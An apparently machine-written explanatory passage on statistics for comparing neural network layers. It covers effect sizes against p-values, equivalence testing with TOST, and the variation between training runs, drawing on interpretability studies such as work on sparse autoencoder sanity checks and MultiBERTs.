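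One can also randomise the autoencoder and keep the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when used as probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The language model was trained in every case, so the result concerns what training the autoencoder adds. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore score well without having found what the network learned, even when the network has learned a great deal.

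## Significance, size of change and claims of no change

A trained layer can score better than every random network by a margin too small to matter. Judging such a result requires the effect size, which is the size of the change. In the tests by Waagen and colleagues, the effect size is the difference in the mean HP statistic, H, between two layers.

### Why p-values do not rank layers

Five results from Waagen and colleagues show that the size of a change and its statistical significance can be only loosely related. The first four come from trained networks and training images.

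| Step | Change in mean H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST, all five networks | +0.001 | 0.001 or less in four, 0.028 in one |
| First dense layer, CIFAR10, third network | +0.051 | 0.080 |
| Softmax, CIFAR10, fourth network | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Softmax, CIFAR10, fifth network | +0.020 | 0.070 |
| Softmax, MNIST, second network before training | −0.030 | 0.280 |

The rise of 0.001 at the MNIST softmax step is significant, although it removes only one crossing link per pair of classes. The rise of 0.051 at the CIFAR10 dense layer removes 51 links per pair and is not significant. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.0003 for the first rise and about 0.036 for the second. After training, nearly all pairs of digits are almost fully separate, so their 45 values hardly vary, while the CIFAR10 values vary widely.

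The difference in H and the starting value of H are together more informative than the commonly used standardised effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the values. For example, a rise in H from 0.997 to 0.998 is small, but it removes one of only three remaining crossing links. Every test compares 45 values with 45 others, so the standardised effect size ranks the results in much the same order as the p-values do. It is about 0.65 for the MNIST softmax step and 0.30 for the dense layer.

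The softmax step also has no weights, so training can change only its inputs, and the step cannot have learned to produce the significant rise in H on training images. On validation images, the same step lowered H. The p-values for a rise were 0.999 or higher in all five MNIST networks, so a test for a fall would have been significant every time. H probably fell because softmax moves each confident output towards the corner that represents the predicted class, which puts a misclassified digit among images of the wrong class.

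### More inputs and smaller p-values

The standard error of a difference shrinks with the square root of the number of independent inputs. Two layers rarely have exactly the same probe accuracy, so an analyst who runs enough inputs can make almost any difference significant. If two blocks of ResNet-50 with accuracies near 32% truly differed by 0.5 points, a test at the 0.025 level would need about 67,000 separate images per block to have an even chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.1 points, the test would need about 1.7 million.

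This happens only when the inputs are the units of shuffling. In the tests of Waagen and colleagues, the units are pairs of classes, and easy pairs stay easier than hard ones no matter how many images the analyst uses.

A p-value does not measure "the size of an effect or the importance of a result", according to the American Statistical Association's principles in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017). An analyst should therefore also report the difference with a confidence interval, and compare both with the smallest change that would matter, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence interval contains every value for the true difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. To find it with a paired permutation test, the analyst subtracts a candidate value from every paired difference, repeats the test, and keeps the candidate if the test does not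 reject it.

Suppose the smallest change in H that matters is 0.02. The interval for the MNIST softmax step lies well within ±0.02, so the rise is statistically significant but too small to matter. The interval implied by the p-value for the dense layer runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, so the layer may have had no effect or may have separated the classes considerably.

### From "not rejected" to "unchanged"

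When discussing trained layers, Waagen and colleagues warn that "failure to reject the null hypothesis does not mean" that a layer brings no improvement. They are less careful about untrained layers. Because no test before the final dense layer was significant, they write that random weights preserve the separation between classes. In their conclusions, they say the method can identify layers acting as "distance-preserving random projections".

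The rise at the last max-pooling layer of the untrained CIFAR10 networks, which the unpaired shuffling missed, contradicts this. In the first network, the p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.11, so the test could not exclude a rise as large as some that training produced in the third convolutional layer. Treating the networks as the units instead gives a 95% interval of about 0.038 to 0.055 for the average rise, which excludes zero and any change below 0.02, at least for these images.

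Even a constant H would not show that a layer preserves distances, because H depends only on their order. For example, a layer that squared every distance would leave H unchanged.

### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim of no meaningful change, the analyst needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the change is at least as large as a margin set beforehand. In the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), a standard method described by Lakens (2017), the analyst tests whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of at least that size. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, such tests gained attention in psychology during the replication crisis, when researchers who had repeated doubtful studies wanted to publish informative null results.

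The method also works with sign flips. In an invented example, an analyst measures the change in H at two layers in six batches of images and has set a margin of 0.02.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the six batches | +0.004, −0.006, +0.009, +0.001, +0.023, −0.003 | +0.034, −0.046, +0.029, −0.019, +0.053, −0.023 |
| Mean change | +0.0047 | +0.0047 |
| p-value for any change (two-sided) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
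| p-value against a rise of 0.02 or more | 0.031 | 0.20 |
| p-value against a fall of 0.02 or more | 0.016 | 0.11 |

To test against a rise of 0.02 or more at layer A, the analyst subtracts 0.02 from every change. Five of the six results are negative and one is +0.003. Only two of the 64 sign patterns give a sum at least this low, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. To test against a fall, the analyst adds 0.02 to every change. All six results are positive, so the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. Both are below 0.05, and the analyst can conclude that the average change at layer A is smaller than 0.02 in either direction. (As in any paired test with few units, this assumes that the changes vary symmetrically around their average.)

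The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the analyst must reject both null hypotheses and at most one of them can be true. Rejecting both is equivalent to finding that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Layer B has the same mean change as layer A and a higher p-value in the ordinary test. Its changes vary so much that the data are consistent with a rise or a fall of 0.02, so the higher p-value is not stronger evidence of no change.

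With the same margin, the evidence about untrained layers depends on the task. For MNIST and for random labels, the published changes and p-values before the final dense layer imply 90% intervals inside ±0.02. The random-label result is weak evidence, since a layer can hardly separate or mix classes that are already random mixtures. For CIFAR10 with true labels, the standard error is about 0.03, so even an observed change of exactly zero would have an interval of ±0.05. The tests therefore could not have shown equivalence within 0.02 on this task, where it would be most interesting. The 0.02 margin is only an illustration, because a margin chosen after seeing the results can be picked to support a preferred conclusion.

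*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. When comparing layers, an analyst could use the smallest change that affects the network's accuracy, or the usual difference between training runs.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) applied TOST to 20 pairs of small networks trained on MNIST. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of all ten digits. Mutlu trained probes on a late layer of each network and compared the probes' accuracy within each pair.

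| Labelled examples per digit | Mean difference (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.005 | −0.031 to 2.041 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.072 to 1.088 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.288 | −0.094 to 0.669 | 0.131 |
| 500 | 0.090 | −0.064 to 0.244 | 0.237 |

The largest difference is not significant, while one about half its size is. With 500 examples per digit, the 90% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.217, well inside the 0.5-point equivalence margin Mutlu set beforehand. With 100 examples, the difference is not significant either, but its 90% interval extends to about 0.6, outside that margin, so those results do not show equivalence.

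A finding of equivalence applies only to the quantity tested. The similarity (CKA) between paired networks, averaged over two layers, was about 0.85, so their representations still differed in ways that hardly affected a probe trained on many examples.

### One trained network or the training procedure

Running more images through one network makes a claim about that network more certain but provides no information about what another training run would produce. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that created it, which includes the architecture, the training data and how the weights are initialized. To support claims about the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT with different initial weights and data orders.

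Sellam and colleagues also developed a bootstrap that resamples both the networks and the test examples. In one study, they measured how closely a system's choice of pronouns for 60 occupations followed the real share of women and men in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original copies. They then compared two treatments that used text with swapped pronouns. The average correlation was 0.256 when the treatment was applied briefly after ordinary training and 0.192 when it was used from the start.

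| What the bootstrap resamples | What the claim covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | New training runs, same occupations | 0.005 |
| Occupations | Same networks, new occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | New training runs and new occupations | 0.132 |

All three rows have essentially the same data and difference, but the evidence is strong only for the claim about these 60 occupations. A claim that a layer "separates the classes" can likewise be about one network, about new training runs, or about new images as well, and each version needs its own measure of uncertainty.

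Independent training runs take a lot of compute, so studies often have few of them. In another experiment, Mutlu replaced ReLU with a variant that lets a small part of negative activations through. The difference between paired networks shrank in all five pairs, by 0.040 on average. A signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the smallest two-sided value possible with five pairs. The consistent direction is some evidence of an effect, so it would be a mistake to report "no effect" because of the p-value.

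### How much networks differ between random starts

The variation between training runs also gives a scale for differences between layers. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared the layers of BERT models that differed only in their random starts. One of their measures was projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which finds the combinations of neurons in two layers that correlate most strongly. By this measure, the seventh layers of two networks were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

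The result depends heavily on the measure. With CKA, the seventh layers of two networks were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit another and measures the remaining mismatch, could distinguish layers four or five apart.

CKA did worse when Ding and colleagues deleted information from a layer. They removed directions from the last layer's representations, starting with those along which the representations varied least, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random starts. CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy on sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached its threshold at about 85% and PWCCA at about 55%. An analyst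 who used CKA with this threshold could therefore declare a layer unchanged after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

More recent studies suggest that some properties of layers carry over between training runs much better than others. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare the layers within each of three training runs. The pattern of similarity between layers was nearly identical across the runs, with correlations above 0.99. However, neighbouring layers tend to be similar in any network, which raises such correlations. The models' blocks also came from an earlier stage of training, so the runs may have been more alike than runs from scratch.

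Exact positions seem to be less stable. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that focus on the previous word or word fragment, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but in the smallest model the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A test on a single run could correctly give a very small p-value for layer 3, yet the result would not hold for many of the other runs.

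The arrangement of classes can also change. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two image classifiers performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. Both networks were limited to two numbers per image, which probably made these differences more likely.

Larger models are not always more consistent across training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters on standard tests varied greatly between runs, even when only the starting weights differed. But Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that, after diverging earlier, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest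 models did not. Predictions also agreed more for function words than for content words, so the number of runs needed may depend on the kind of input.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) shows how to handle several runs. The study trained ten networks for each of three training objectives. The ten networks for each objective form 45 pairs, which overlap as the 45 pairs of CIFAR10 classes do. To allow for this overlap, the study calculated its confidence intervals by leaving out one network at a time. When it compared objectives, its permutation tests kept networks with the same random seed together.
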